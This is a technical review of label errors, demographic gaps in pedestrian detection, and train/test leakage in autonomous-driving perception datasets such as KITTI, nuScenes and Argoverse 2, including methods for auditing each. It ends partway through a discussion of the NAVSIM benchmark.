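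KITTI also contains boxes with no visible vehicle in them. In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) examined KITTI MoSeg, a subset of 1,449 frames, and judged that 612 boxes, or 8.2%, marked no visible vehicle or duplicated another box. MoSeg's makers had converted three-dimensional boxes into two-dimensional ones, which probably explains many of these cases, since a car hidden behind a lorry can still have a three-dimensional box. About a tenth of the labels remained open to interpretation even after the researchers wrote stricter rules. The rules allowed a box to be 3 pixels off, for example, but on a vehicle of 15 by 15 pixels that can make the box's area 44% too large.

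### Lyft, Argoverse, nuScenes, Waymo and Cityscapes

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that annotators spent more than an hour and a half on each finely labelled image. As a test, two people separately labelled the same 30 images and gave 96% of the pixels the same class. Agreement can be this high even if annotators omit 11% of the objects, because road, sky and buildings fill most of the picture and a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels.

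Newer datasets contain larger errors closer to the car. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched all 46 scenes of the ride-hailing company Lyft's validation set and found objects without labels in 32 of them. One unlabelled object was a black truck less than 25 metres from the recording car. A commercial vendor had labelled the data. The researchers, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, found so many errors that they stopped counting individual boxes, so there is no error rate per object.

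Argoverse 2, another American dataset, contains misplaced boxes. A lidar scan takes about 100 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. The annotators seem to have fitted boxes to the lidar points without correcting for when the sensor captured them. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* covers ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, the truck dataset MAN TruckScenes and a private collection. The errors lay mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, but not with distance from the recording car. The ten Argoverse sequences were those with the fastest traffic, so the average error over the whole dataset is presumably smaller. Such errors can also affect camera-based perception, because networks that estimate distance from images commonly learn it from boxes drawn in lidar data.

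Less evidence is available for nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. Chan and colleagues show that some nuScenes images have unlabelled vehicles and empty boxes despite the dataset's published labelling instructions, but they give no error rate. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found at least 5.69% of the lidar points in the nuScenes validation set wrongly labelled. For Waymo, *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) compares box sizes with factory dimensions. The box for one Toyota Prius is 0.4 metres wider than the car because it includes the side mirrors. The box for a Ford pickup is 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because of an antenna. Including the mirrors is arguably right if the label is meant to help a car pass closely, but including the antenna is hard to defend.

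### Checking labels against neighbouring frames

Relabelling a large dataset many times is too expensive, so researchers look for ways to have people check only suspicious labels. One way is to look for labelled objects that vanish, jump or change size from one frame to the next, since real objects don't. Kang and colleagues built Fixy, a tool based on this principle.

Fixy takes as input the human labels and the boxes that a lidar-based detector draws on the same recording. It treats boxes from the two sources as one object if they overlap strongly in the same frame, and it links boxes that overlap from frame to frame into a track. It can link boxes from several sensors in the same way. Fixy also learns from existing labels how common each volume and speed is for each class. To find objects that the labelers missed, it drops every track that contains a human label and ranks the remaining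 objects, which only the detector reported, by how normal they look.

Suppose the detector reports a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is the average of their logarithms, (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17. If the volume had changed sharply between frames and the likelihoods were 0.05, 0.39 and 0.05, the score would be −2.31. The steady track ranks higher because it is more likely to be a real truck that the annotators missed than a detector error.

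To measure how many missing labels Fixy finds, the researchers exhaustively searched one 15-second scene of Toyota's own data. The vendor's labels lacked 24 objects, and Fixy's top ten suggestions per class included 18 of them (75%). For its internal data, the team concentrated on a scene that had failed an audit, so 24 may be more than usual. On the Lyft data, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for rules that engineers wrote by hand. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that both the vendor and Toyota's first audit had missed.

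The Argoverse audit uses the same principle with a more detailed model of vehicle motion. An algorithm shifts and rotates the boxes in a track until they follow a path a vehicle could drive and contain the lidar points, corrected for the object's motion. The adjusted boxes contained 17.5% more of the corrected points than the original boxes. The vehicles' true positions are unknown, so the reported errors are distances between the original and adjusted boxes.

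### Looking where the training loss is high

The loss measures how far a network's output is from the label, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If most labels are right, a trained network's outputs will match them, and a wrong label will stand out by its high loss. Suppose the network gives an object a probability of 0.95 of being a pedestrian and 0.02 of being a cyclist. The classification loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 if the label is "pedestrian" and −ln 0.02 = 3.9 if the label is "cyclist".

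In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) use the losses of two-stage detectors to find label errors. These detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify them and adjust their boxes. The researchers run the trained detector on the images to be checked and add the existing labels to its proposals, so that every label gets examined. For each box, they add up the classification and position losses from both stages. An overlooked pedestrian gets a high loss because the network is confident there is an object where the labels have only background. A labeled box with nothing in it gets a high loss because the network is confident there is only background. A wrong class raises the classification loss, and a misplaced box raises the position loss. People then review the boxes in order, starting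 with the highest loss.

Among the 200 highest losses on the driving dataset BDD100K, the researchers found 34 label errors, 26 of which were wrong classes. On KITTI they found 96, of which 75 were boxes around nothing visible, often the same car hidden behind the same bus in frame after frame. None of the 96 was a missing label, although KITTI's labels omit hundreds of pedestrians. Similarly, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, only one of 50 errors was a missing label. When they restricted the list to boxes that overlapped no label, the top 200 contained 125 missing labels. An engineer who does not already suspect missing labels could easily conclude from the unrestricted list that there are none.

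### What share of the errors each search finds

Penquitt and colleagues used their new labels to compare search methods on real errors rather than artificial ones. They tested loss inspection; ObjectLab, which scores disagreements between detections and labels; and MetaDetect, in which a second model estimates whether a detection is right. As a baseline, they ranked all detections without a matching label by the detector's confidence. For each method, the table gives the share of known errors it found and the share of its suggestions that were real errors, at the setting that best balanced the two.

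| Method | KITTI: found | KITTI: suggestions correct | Cityscapes: found | Cityscapes: suggestions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss inspection | 25% | 21% | 41% | 19% |
| ObjectLab | 34% | 41% | 39% | 24% |
| MetaDetect | 16% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| Detector's confidence | 62% | 57% | 44% | 28% |

Loss inspection missed three quarters of the known errors in KITTI and more than half in Cityscapes. The simple ranking did better than every specialised method. The comparison is slightly unfair to loss inspection, which needs a two-stage detector and so could not use the same detector as the other methods. Reviewing every unmatched detection would find almost all the errors, but fewer than one in 50 suggestions would reveal a label error.

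A search for label errors that relies on a detector cannot find a pedestrian for whom the detector never drew a box, however the results are ranked. Fixy has the same limit. In the 2025 audit of KITTI pedestrians, 330 people at least 25 pixels tall had no label or a misplaced one by a strict standard of agreement. Of these, the detector YOLOX found at most 186 and another, Cascade R-CNN, at most 260. When smaller people were included, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

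Repeated human annotation does better, cutting the share of omitted objects by about 72% in KITTI and 66% in Cityscapes, measured against the experts' search. It is also easy to do badly. When the researchers replaced their two questions and follow-ups with one question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", and asked 11 people, the corrections introduced several hundred new errors. They concluded that simplified relabelling added more errors than it removed.

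Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2025) tried to replace the human reviewer with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. In *AutoVDC*, a detector flags disagreements with the labels and the model then checks each one. The researchers corrupted about 30% of the labels in their KITTI test images, and a model they had trained for this job removed 696 of the 758 false labels along with 46 correct ones. It also flagged 71 of the untouched labels, of which 39 were real mistakes, mostly boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera.

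The method's success with artificial errors probably overstates how well it finds real ones, because the researchers placed the artificial errors at random. Vasa and colleagues warn that a detector may learn an error that recurs throughout a dataset and so fail to flag it. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents with a consistent pattern of mislabelling, a model-based search found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The search gave an estimated error rate of 2% to 6%, while human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages.

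### When the labels and the detector miss the same people

Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the labels omit 100, mostly people who are hard to see. The detector also has trouble detecting the same people.

| | Real pedestrians | Detector finds | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 900 | 840 | 60 |
| Not labelled | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 130 |

The test can only use the 900 labelled pedestrians, of which the detector missed 60, so the measured miss rate is 6.7%. The detector missed 130 of all 1,000 pedestrians, so the true miss rate is 13%. The 30 unlabelled pedestrians that it did find count as false alarms.

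If the detector missed unlabelled pedestrians at the same rate as labelled ones, the true miss rate would also be 6.7%. The measured rate is too low if the detector is more likely to miss the people the labels omit, and the test cannot show whether it is. A team that knew only that its labels omitted one pedestrian in ten could conclude only that the true miss rate lay between 6%, if the detector found all of the omitted people, and 16%, if it found none.

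If engineers improve the detector so that it finds 80 of the 100 unlabelled pedestrians and does as well as before on the labelled ones, the true miss rate falls from 13% to 8%. The measured miss rate stays at 6.7%, and supposed false alarms rise from 30 to 80. Engineers who use this test to choose between the two versions will keep the old one, which is more dangerous.

Something like this overlap occurs in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors trained on the original labels against both those labels and the new ones. The mAP of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, was 0.747 on the original labels and 0.267 on the new ones, and the scores of two other detectors fell about as far. Part of the drop occurred because the new labels also cover the "don't care" areas, which changes the task. But the score of Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt and had not been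 adapted to KITTI, rose from 0.292 to 0.394, probably because many of the detections counted as false alarms under the original labels were real objects. The detectors trained on KITTI had evidently learned to miss the kinds of objects its labels omit.

### Errors in training labels

A network can tolerate many random errors in its training labels because they average out, but errors that follow a pattern do not. If annotators miss one pedestrian in ten at random, the network still sees boxes on nine tenths of similar people and learns to report such a person with a confidence of about 0.9, far above most thresholds.

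Schubert and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors by corrupting 20% of the training labels in a daytime, clear-weather part of BDD100K. They deleted boxes, swapped classes, shifted boxes and added boxes that contained no object, in equal parts. On intact test labels, one detector's mAP fell from 0.521 to 0.503, and that of a detector with more parameters fell from 0.568 to 0.529. The researchers suspect that a larger network has more capacity to memorise the errors. Training on the corrupted labels also made label errors harder to find. With the smaller network, the best combined score for precision and errors found dropped from 57% to 36%.

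*3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021) reports both effects in an experiment with household and warehouse objects. A network trained on slightly inaccurate labels outlined large objects about as well as the labels did, or better, so some errors had averaged out. For scooters, whose fine details the labels consistently left out, the network's overlap with the true outline was 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the labels.

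Real driving data contains several kinds of label error, and correcting them has had mixed results. Chan and colleagues trained three detectors on the original KITTI MoSeg labels and on three corrected versions. When the test labels were redrawn, the detectors did best if a person had also redrawn the training labels as completely as possible. Better labels improved mAP by up to 9%. Deleting only the empty boxes helped two of the detectors but made the third, DETR, worse by 0.03 to 0.04. DETR needs a lot of training data, and the researchers suggest that losing those examples may have hurt it, or that the wrong boxes may have helped it to generalise. The dataset has only 1,449 frames, so these results are weak evidence about the millions of images that a carmaker uses.

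### Errors in test labels

Each wrong test label makes a correct detection count as wrong or hides a miss, and a larger test set with the same faults doesn't remove this bias. When Vasa and colleagues corrupted their KITTI test labels, the average precision of an unchanged detector fell from 0.38 to 0.22, and the share of objects it was credited with finding fell from 54% to 36%. After the automatic clean-up, they measured 0.33 and 54%. The corruption had a much larger effect than the 20% of bad training labels had on BDD100K, but the comparison is rough because the datasets, detectors and kinds of error differ.

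Label errors of a realistic size are enough to change which detector leads a benchmark. To test their effect on the detector VoxelNeXt, the Argoverse researchers treated the published validation labels as correct and moved the boxes at random by distances similar to the errors they had found. VoxelNeXt's average precision fell from 0.305 to 0.260, a drop about twice as large as its lead over the previous best detector, which scored 0.282.

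In the KITTI and Cityscapes audit, rankings mostly held even where scores changed a great deal. A team choosing between two detectors can therefore often tolerate faulty test labels, though the example of the improved pedestrian detector shows that they can lead to the wrong choice. A team that has to state how many pedestrians its car will miss needs accurate scores, so its test labels have to be better than its training labels. Researchers sometimes do the opposite. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* follows earlier work in removing the wrongly labelled nuScenes points for training and leaving them in for validation, which keeps the comparison between models fair but makes all their scores a little too low.

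## Pedestrian detectors tested by age, sex and skin tone

Even with accurate labels, an overall miss rate can hide poor detection of a small group of people, just as it can hide poor detection in rain. If a test set contains 50 children and 950 adults, and a detector misses 30% of the children (15) and 10% of the adults (95), the overall miss rate is 11%, close to the rate for adults alone. If a new version misses 40% of the children and 9% of the adults, the overall rate falls to about 10.6%, so engineers who look only at that figure will choose the version that misses more children.

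Driving datasets rarely record the age or sex of pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added labels for both to public street images and compared eight detectors. The paper first appeared online in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. Its title later changed, as did one of its main results.

### Eight detectors and 8,311 images

Four of the detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) find many kinds of object, and the other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) specialise in pedestrians. The researchers used trained models that other groups had published. The test images came from CityPersons (1,525 images), EuroCity Persons (2,427 by day and 2,126 by night) and BDD100K (2,233).

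Two annotators independently labeled pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across datasets and attributes. They labeled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, whose age and sex are easier to judge. This gave 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age, and 591 (3%) of the age labels were for children.

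For skin tone, the researchers reused 3,513 existing labels from BDD100K, 789 of them for darker skin. The labels come from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which found that several detectors did worse on people in the darker half of a six-step skin-tone scale. The European images showed too few darker-skinned people for a comparison.

A pedestrian counted as detected if a detector's box overlapped the labelled box with an IoU above 0.5. Groups were compared by subtracting one group's miss rate from the other's. This measure leaves out false alarms, because a box with no pedestrian in it can't be assigned an age or sex.

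### Children, women and darker skin

Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults. In the first version of the paper, the average miss rate was 46.6% for children and 26.9% for adults, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. In the published version, the gap is 20.1 points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The gap between a detector's miss rates for children and adults is a poor guide to which detector is safest for children. Faster R-CNN missed 28.3% of children and 6.9% of adults, a gap of 21.3 percentage points. PRNet had a smaller gap, 16.6 points, but missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults.

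The first version also compared day and night. These are its miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |
| Men | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Women | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| Lighter skin | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Darker skin | 35.2% | 58.0% |

At night, the gap between children and adults grew from 22 to 27 points. Women and men had nearly the same miss rate by day, but at night the detectors missed women 3.5 points more often, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. This finding is also in the published version. In rain, the detectors missed men 3.8 points more often on average, but this difference was not significant.

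The first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the published version puts the overall gap at 0.44 points, and its abstract reports no skin-tone gap. Almost all of the first version's average came from two detectors. YOLOX missed 38.8% of darker-skinned and 8.1% of lighter-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 38.8% and 10.8%. The average gap for the other six was about 0.2 points, and at night they missed darker-skinned people about 2 points less often.

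The earlier 7.5% figure had already spread by then. King's College London's press release *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* repeated it and named uneven training data as a major cause. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the research as a hazard, meaning a plausible risk with no recorded injury.

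### Newer detectors

Later studies have tested newer detectors, but mostly on other attributes. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compared eight detectors, including three variants of the general-purpose YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They had no labels for age, sex or skin tone, and instead worked out each person's posture from marked points on the body.

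On average, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, which matters because a pedestrian crossing the road usually appears side-on. Hidden ankles, knees or hips raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 5 points for a hidden eye, ear or nose. A parked car can hide these lower joints when someone steps out from behind it.

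Detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller posture gaps, but Li and colleagues' results for age do not follow this pattern. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall, yet their gaps for children were 21 and 23 points, above the average.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested YOLO11 for differences by sex, ethnicity and skin tone on two sets of labelled photographs. It found small differences and attributes them to the photographs rather than to the detector. The photographs were not driving images, so the results are weak evidence of how well YOLO11 detects pedestrians who appear small in the image on a dark street.

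Repeating the age test is difficult because few datasets identify children. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) names only one public dataset with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) says that commonly used datasets often fail to show young pedestrians in varied conditions. Li and colleagues' miss rates describe the detectors of 2023 and may not apply to current ones.

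### Why detectors miss more children

Scarce training images, usually the first explanation offered, may contribute to the detection gap. Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians in Li and colleagues' test, and if they are as rare in training images, they have little influence on what a network learns. The study did not vary the training data, so its results cannot show how much this matters. The published version resamples the test images, which changes the detectors' scores but not what they learned.

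A group's rarity also doesn't reliably predict how often detectors miss it. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images, people with straight arms outnumbered people with a bent elbow by three to one, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms more often. In one comparison, the researchers trained YOLOv12-S further on CityPersons without changing the network's design. When they counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5. Extra pedestrian images can therefore narrow one gap while widening another. A direct test of whether more images of children improve their detection would train the same network with and without those images.

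Small size in the image is a better-supported explanation for why detectors miss children more often. A child one metre tall has the same height in pixels at 40 metres as a 1.75-metre adult at 70 metres. Li and colleagues found that bounding boxes tended to be small both for children and for undetected pedestrians. However, they compared only the two distributions and did not check whether detectors miss children more often than adults of the same height in pixels.

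Newer detectors are still less accurate on small pedestrians. In *MicroVision* (2026), RF-DETR reached an average precision of 0.869 on large pedestrians and 0.438 on small ones. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95 and is strict for small boxes.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used a driving simulator to keep the scene constant while changing the pedestrian. The detector they tested, DETR, did worse on small bodies, but the difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. This suggests that size in the image is a main cause, but it is not conclusive because the comparison by distance used the detector's average confidence in the people it found, which leaves out the people it missed.

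Pedestrians' size in the image does not explain every gap. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people taller than 110 pixels, the posture gaps kept the same direction and were about as large.

The effect of low contrast is harder to assess because Li and colleagues measured contrast over the whole image, which can be high even when a person in a dark coat is hard to see against a hedge. They found that the gaps for women and darker-skinned people grew in low-contrast images, while the gap for children showed no clear pattern. Clothing might explain why detectors miss more women at night, but they had no clothing labels to test that.

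Pathiraja and colleagues also tested DETR on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs labelled for skin tone and lighting. DETR did better on lighter-skinned people in well-lit photographs, but the gap almost disappeared in dim ones. If darkness hid darker skin, one would expect the opposite. When the team kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. In the simulator, where clothes covered everything but the face and hands, skin tone made little difference. Findings about skin tone evidently depend heavily on which images researchers choose.

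Uneven labels could make the measured gap too small or too large. If the original annotators overlooked children more often than adults, those children are missing from the test, and the true gap may be larger than 20 points. If they drew looser boxes around children, some correct detections would fail the IoU test and the gap would look too large. As in BMD-45, the high kappa covers only people who already had a box.

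### Splitting the score

Engineers can separate some of these causes by calculating each group's miss rate within bands of size, distance and light level. Here is an invented breakdown of the 1,000 pedestrians from the start of this section.

| Height in the image | Children | Missed | Adults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels or more | 20 | 2 (10%) | 750 | 45 (6%) |
| Under 100 pixels | 30 | 13 (43%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
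| All | 50 | 15 (30%) | 950 | 95 (10%) |

If the detector missed children at the adult rate in each size band, it would miss 6% of the 20 children in one band and 25% of the 30 in the other, or about 8.7 children (17%). The children's smaller size therefore accounts for about 7 of the 20 points between the groups, and the other 13 have some other cause. Engineers could add higher-resolution cameras to reduce the part due to size, and try training on more images of children to reduce the rest.

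With 13 misses among the 30 small children in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 27% to 61%, so its lower end is close to the adults' 25%. Even a much larger test set can have few children in a particular condition. If 5% of 10,000 pedestrians are children, the set has 500 children. If a fifth of them appear at night, that leaves 100, or about 33 in each of three distance bands. If it rains in a tenth of the images, each band has about three children at night in the rain.

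Li and colleagues' test has the same problem. Their percentages imply that the night results rest on 71 children and the rain results on 20. Faster R-CNN missed five of those 20, which is compatible with a true miss rate from 11% to 47%. A quota of 5% children, like the one in Peng and colleagues' example, would not be enough for such a test. Engineers would have to deliberately collect images of children at night and in rain, then weight the results by how often such scenes occur when calculating an overall score.

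The 50-pixel limit also excludes many of the children most relevant to emergency braking. *Descriptor* (2026) calculates that automatic braking requires two thermal cameras to detect a one-metre child whose image is only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels tall, depending on the camera. These thresholds do not carry over directly to a colour camera with higher resolution, which would capture the same child in more pixels. But they show that a test restricted to tall, unobstructed figures can leave out children the car must start braking for.

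### From research detectors to cars on the road

Li and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on single images, not any carmaker's product. A production car may combine several cameras with radar or lidar, follow each person over many frames, run more than one model, and use models trained on far more data. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera, but it still receives fewer reflections from a small child than from an adult.

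How much the extra frames help depends on why the detector misses children. If it misses 30% of children in any single frame, and the misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a child in ten frames in a row is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If it misses the same 30% of children in every frame, because they are small and half in shadow, ten frames are no better than one. The miss rate on single images is 30% in both cases. Real detectors probably lie in between, since a child's size, clothing and background change little over ten frames, which may last less than a second. Several models trained on the same images may also miss the same children.

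The 20-point gap is a good reason to ask carmakers for miss rates by age, measured over a car's whole approach to a pedestrian with every sensor in use. The gap does not show how often any car on sale fails to detect a child, or how often children are hit. Crash statistics are a poor substitute for these rates because children are a small share of pedestrians and some crashes are never recorded.

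## Overlap between training and test images at Volvo Cars and in nuScenes

A miss rate predicts performance on the road only if the test images are new to the network. Checking that no file is in both the training and test sets would largely ensure this for separate photographs, but not for driving data, which comes from video and contains many images that are almost the same.

At 36 km/h, a car whose camera records ten frames a second moves one metre between frames. Suppose engineers randomly assign 70% of all frames to the training set and 30% to the test set. About 9% of test frames (0.3 × 0.3) will have both neighbours in the test set. The other 91% will have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a metre away and showing the same pedestrian. The detector can score well on such a frame by memorising the scene.

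Putting each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set removes this overlap, but the two sets can still show the same places because recording cars often return to the same streets. Two drives on different days can show the same junction and signs, and some of the same parked cars.

### Splitting one dataset six ways

Md Abu Ahammed Babu, who works at Volvo Cars and does research at the University of Gothenburg, has studied leakage in a series of experiments. *Impact of Image Data Splitting on the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of splitting an industrial dataset of high-definition driving images, using the object detector YOLOv7. The detector reached an mAP of 0.943 when the images were split by similarity, 0.841 when they were split by frame, and 0.118 when they were split by object.

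A split by frames mostly tests the detector on scenes it saw in training, captured a moment earlier or later. A split by similarity, as the group describes it in a follow-up study, makes the training and test sets as alike as possible, so most test images closely resemble a training image. Both splits therefore give scores that are too optimistic for a car that will drive on new streets.

The lowest score can underestimate how well a network will perform, because dividing images by the objects in them can put most examples of one kind of object on the same side of the split. A network trained on very few cyclists will miss the cyclists in the test set, but that shows little about a product whose training set contains plenty of them. A carmaker needs a split that reproduces the difference between its training data and the roads its customers use, so the test images should come from other places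 and days but show similar kinds of objects. The researchers similarly considered splits by sequences from different geographical locations the most objective, and found that random selection gave the most flattering scores.

A follow-up study, *Exploring Image Similarity-Based Splitting Techniques in Automotive Perception Systems* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), compared four measures of similarity for splitting images into training and test sets. Splits based on what the images contain, rather than how they look, gave scores 12% to 47% higher. Babu's thesis, *Handling Data Leakage in Automotive Datasets for Object Detection* (2025), which brings the experiments together, describes this as an improvement in performance. But each split also changes the test set, so the higher scores may only mean that the test became easier. To show that one split trains a better detector, the researchers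 would have to score all the detectors on a further set of images from other places. The thesis concludes that even modest overlap between training and test sets can inflate a score.

### D-LeDe, a test for leakage

Engineers who inherit a train/test split often don't know how it was made. *D-LeDe* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether the training and test images overlap. The method deliberately adds test images to the training set and measures how much the network improves. The gain is large if the test images are new to the network and small if it has already trained on near-copies.

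1. Train the detector on the existing split and record its mAP and F1-score on the test set. (The F1-score combines precision with the share of objects found.)
2. Copy a random 10% of the test images into the training set, and remove as many training images so that its size stays the same.
3. Retrain the detector, test it on the unchanged test set, and divide the gain in each score by the previous score.
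4. Repeat with 20% of the test images.
5. If the scores rise by 5% or less in these steps, suspect that the original split already had leakage.

The researchers derived the 5% threshold from Cirrus, a public set of 6,285 images in seven sequences, each from a different place in Silicon Valley. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes Cirrus as a dataset from Volvo Cars. The researchers trained YOLOv7 on five sequences and tested it on the other two, which contain 1,790 images. At each step they leaked another 179 images, and they repeated each step ten times with different random choices. They then applied the method to KITTI, training on the first 5,231 labelled images and testing on the remaining 2,250.

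| Test images copied into training | mAP on Cirrus | mAP on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 0.852 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.856 |
| 20% | about 0.68 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.921 |

(For Cirrus at 20%, the paper prints 0.701, the same figure as for 30%. Its stated gain of 14.1% implies about 0.68.)

On Cirrus, mAP rose by 22% and then 14%. On KITTI, it rose by only 0.5% and then 1.2%, so D-LeDe indicated leakage there. A second check supported this result. The researchers computed a perceptual hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes little with rescaling or colour adjustments. Two images usually look alike if their fingerprints differ in at most 10 positions. Cirrus had 47 such pairs of training and test images, and KITTI had more than 27,000, including 851 with identical fingerprints.

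The KITTI split had leakage, but the fingerprints are better evidence of it than D-LeDe. To pass D-LeDe, a detector has to gain more than 5% twice, or more than 10% in total. On KITTI, copying every test image into the training set raised mAP by only 8%. A detector that starts at 0.852 has little room to improve, so a clean split of easy images could fail the test in the same way. Fingerprints also take far less compute than the 20 or so training runs that D-LeDe needs with ten repetitions. D-LeDe could still be useful for overlap that fingerprints miss, if researchers can set a threshold that allows for the starting score.

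This particular split of KITTI is also at fault. Two nearly identical images are numbered 17 and 6279, which suggests that the images are in shuffled order and that cutting the list at number 5,231 works like a random split. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) divides the same 7,481 images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and no drive contributes images to both sets.

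In *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*, Babu, Staron and colleagues (2026) extended the search to six public datasets. They compared images using fingerprints and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise what an image shows. They found 4,513 nearly identical pairs in KITTI, involving 25% of its test images, and 562 in the Zenseact Open Dataset, involving 5% of its test images. BDD100K, ONCE, Cirrus and SODA10M had at most three pairs each. The D-LeDe experiment also had 4,513 pairs whose fingerprints differed in at most two positions, so both counts probably describe the same KITTI split.

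Four of the six datasets are therefore nearly free of duplicate images, but their test sets may still not be independent of their training sets. Photographs of the same junction taken in sunshine and in rain, or from opposite lanes, can look different enough to pass a check for duplicates.

### The same streets in nuScenes and Argoverse 2

The effect of shared places is easiest to see in online mapping, where a network maps the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor data, without a stored map. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, audited the two datasets researchers use most for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their makers had divided the recordings by time, which keeps the same moving vehicle from appearing in the same position in both the training and test data. But both datasets cover small areas, about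 5 square kilometres for nuScenes and 17 for Argoverse 2, and the recording cars returned to the same streets many times. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 45% and 42% in Argoverse 2.

The researchers made new splits in which the training, validation and test areas do not overlap. One version tests on new streets in the same cities, and another tests on new cities. They then retrained the existing methods. These are the mAP scores of MapTRv2, the best camera-only method they tested on nuScenes. The scoring compares the positions of predicted and real lines instead of using IoU.

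| Dataset | Original split | New streets, same cities | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.727 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.653 | 0.552 | 0.455 |

Across the methods, the average loss on new streets was more than 0.35 on nuScenes and more than 0.12 on Argoverse 2. The researchers conclude that nuScenes is too small for training current mapping methods. In one example, a network trained on the original split drew the branch to a parallel road that none of its cameras could see. The network used images from a single moment, so it must have identified the place and reproduced the map it memorised in training.

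Leakage also exaggerated the benefit of more training data. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its mAP rose by up to 0.249 on the original split but by at most 0.007 on the separated one. A team that relied on the original split could have spent heavily on labelling frames that hardly helped on new streets. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, however, so a leaky benchmark may be good enough for choosing between designs.

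Overlap between training and test locations matters less for some set-ups. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) combines a car's sensors with aerial images. For a map of 60 by 30 metres, it scored 0.540 outside the training area on the original nuScenes split, close to the 0.547 it reached on a separated split. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar places was much larger for a map of 100 by 50 metres. A larger map includes more road that the car cannot see, so a remembered layout helps more.

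### Two networks on the same unseen scenes

A model may score lower on a new split partly because the test streets are harder. To rule this out, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, tested different versions of each model on the same scenes. They studied NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split by place, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places.

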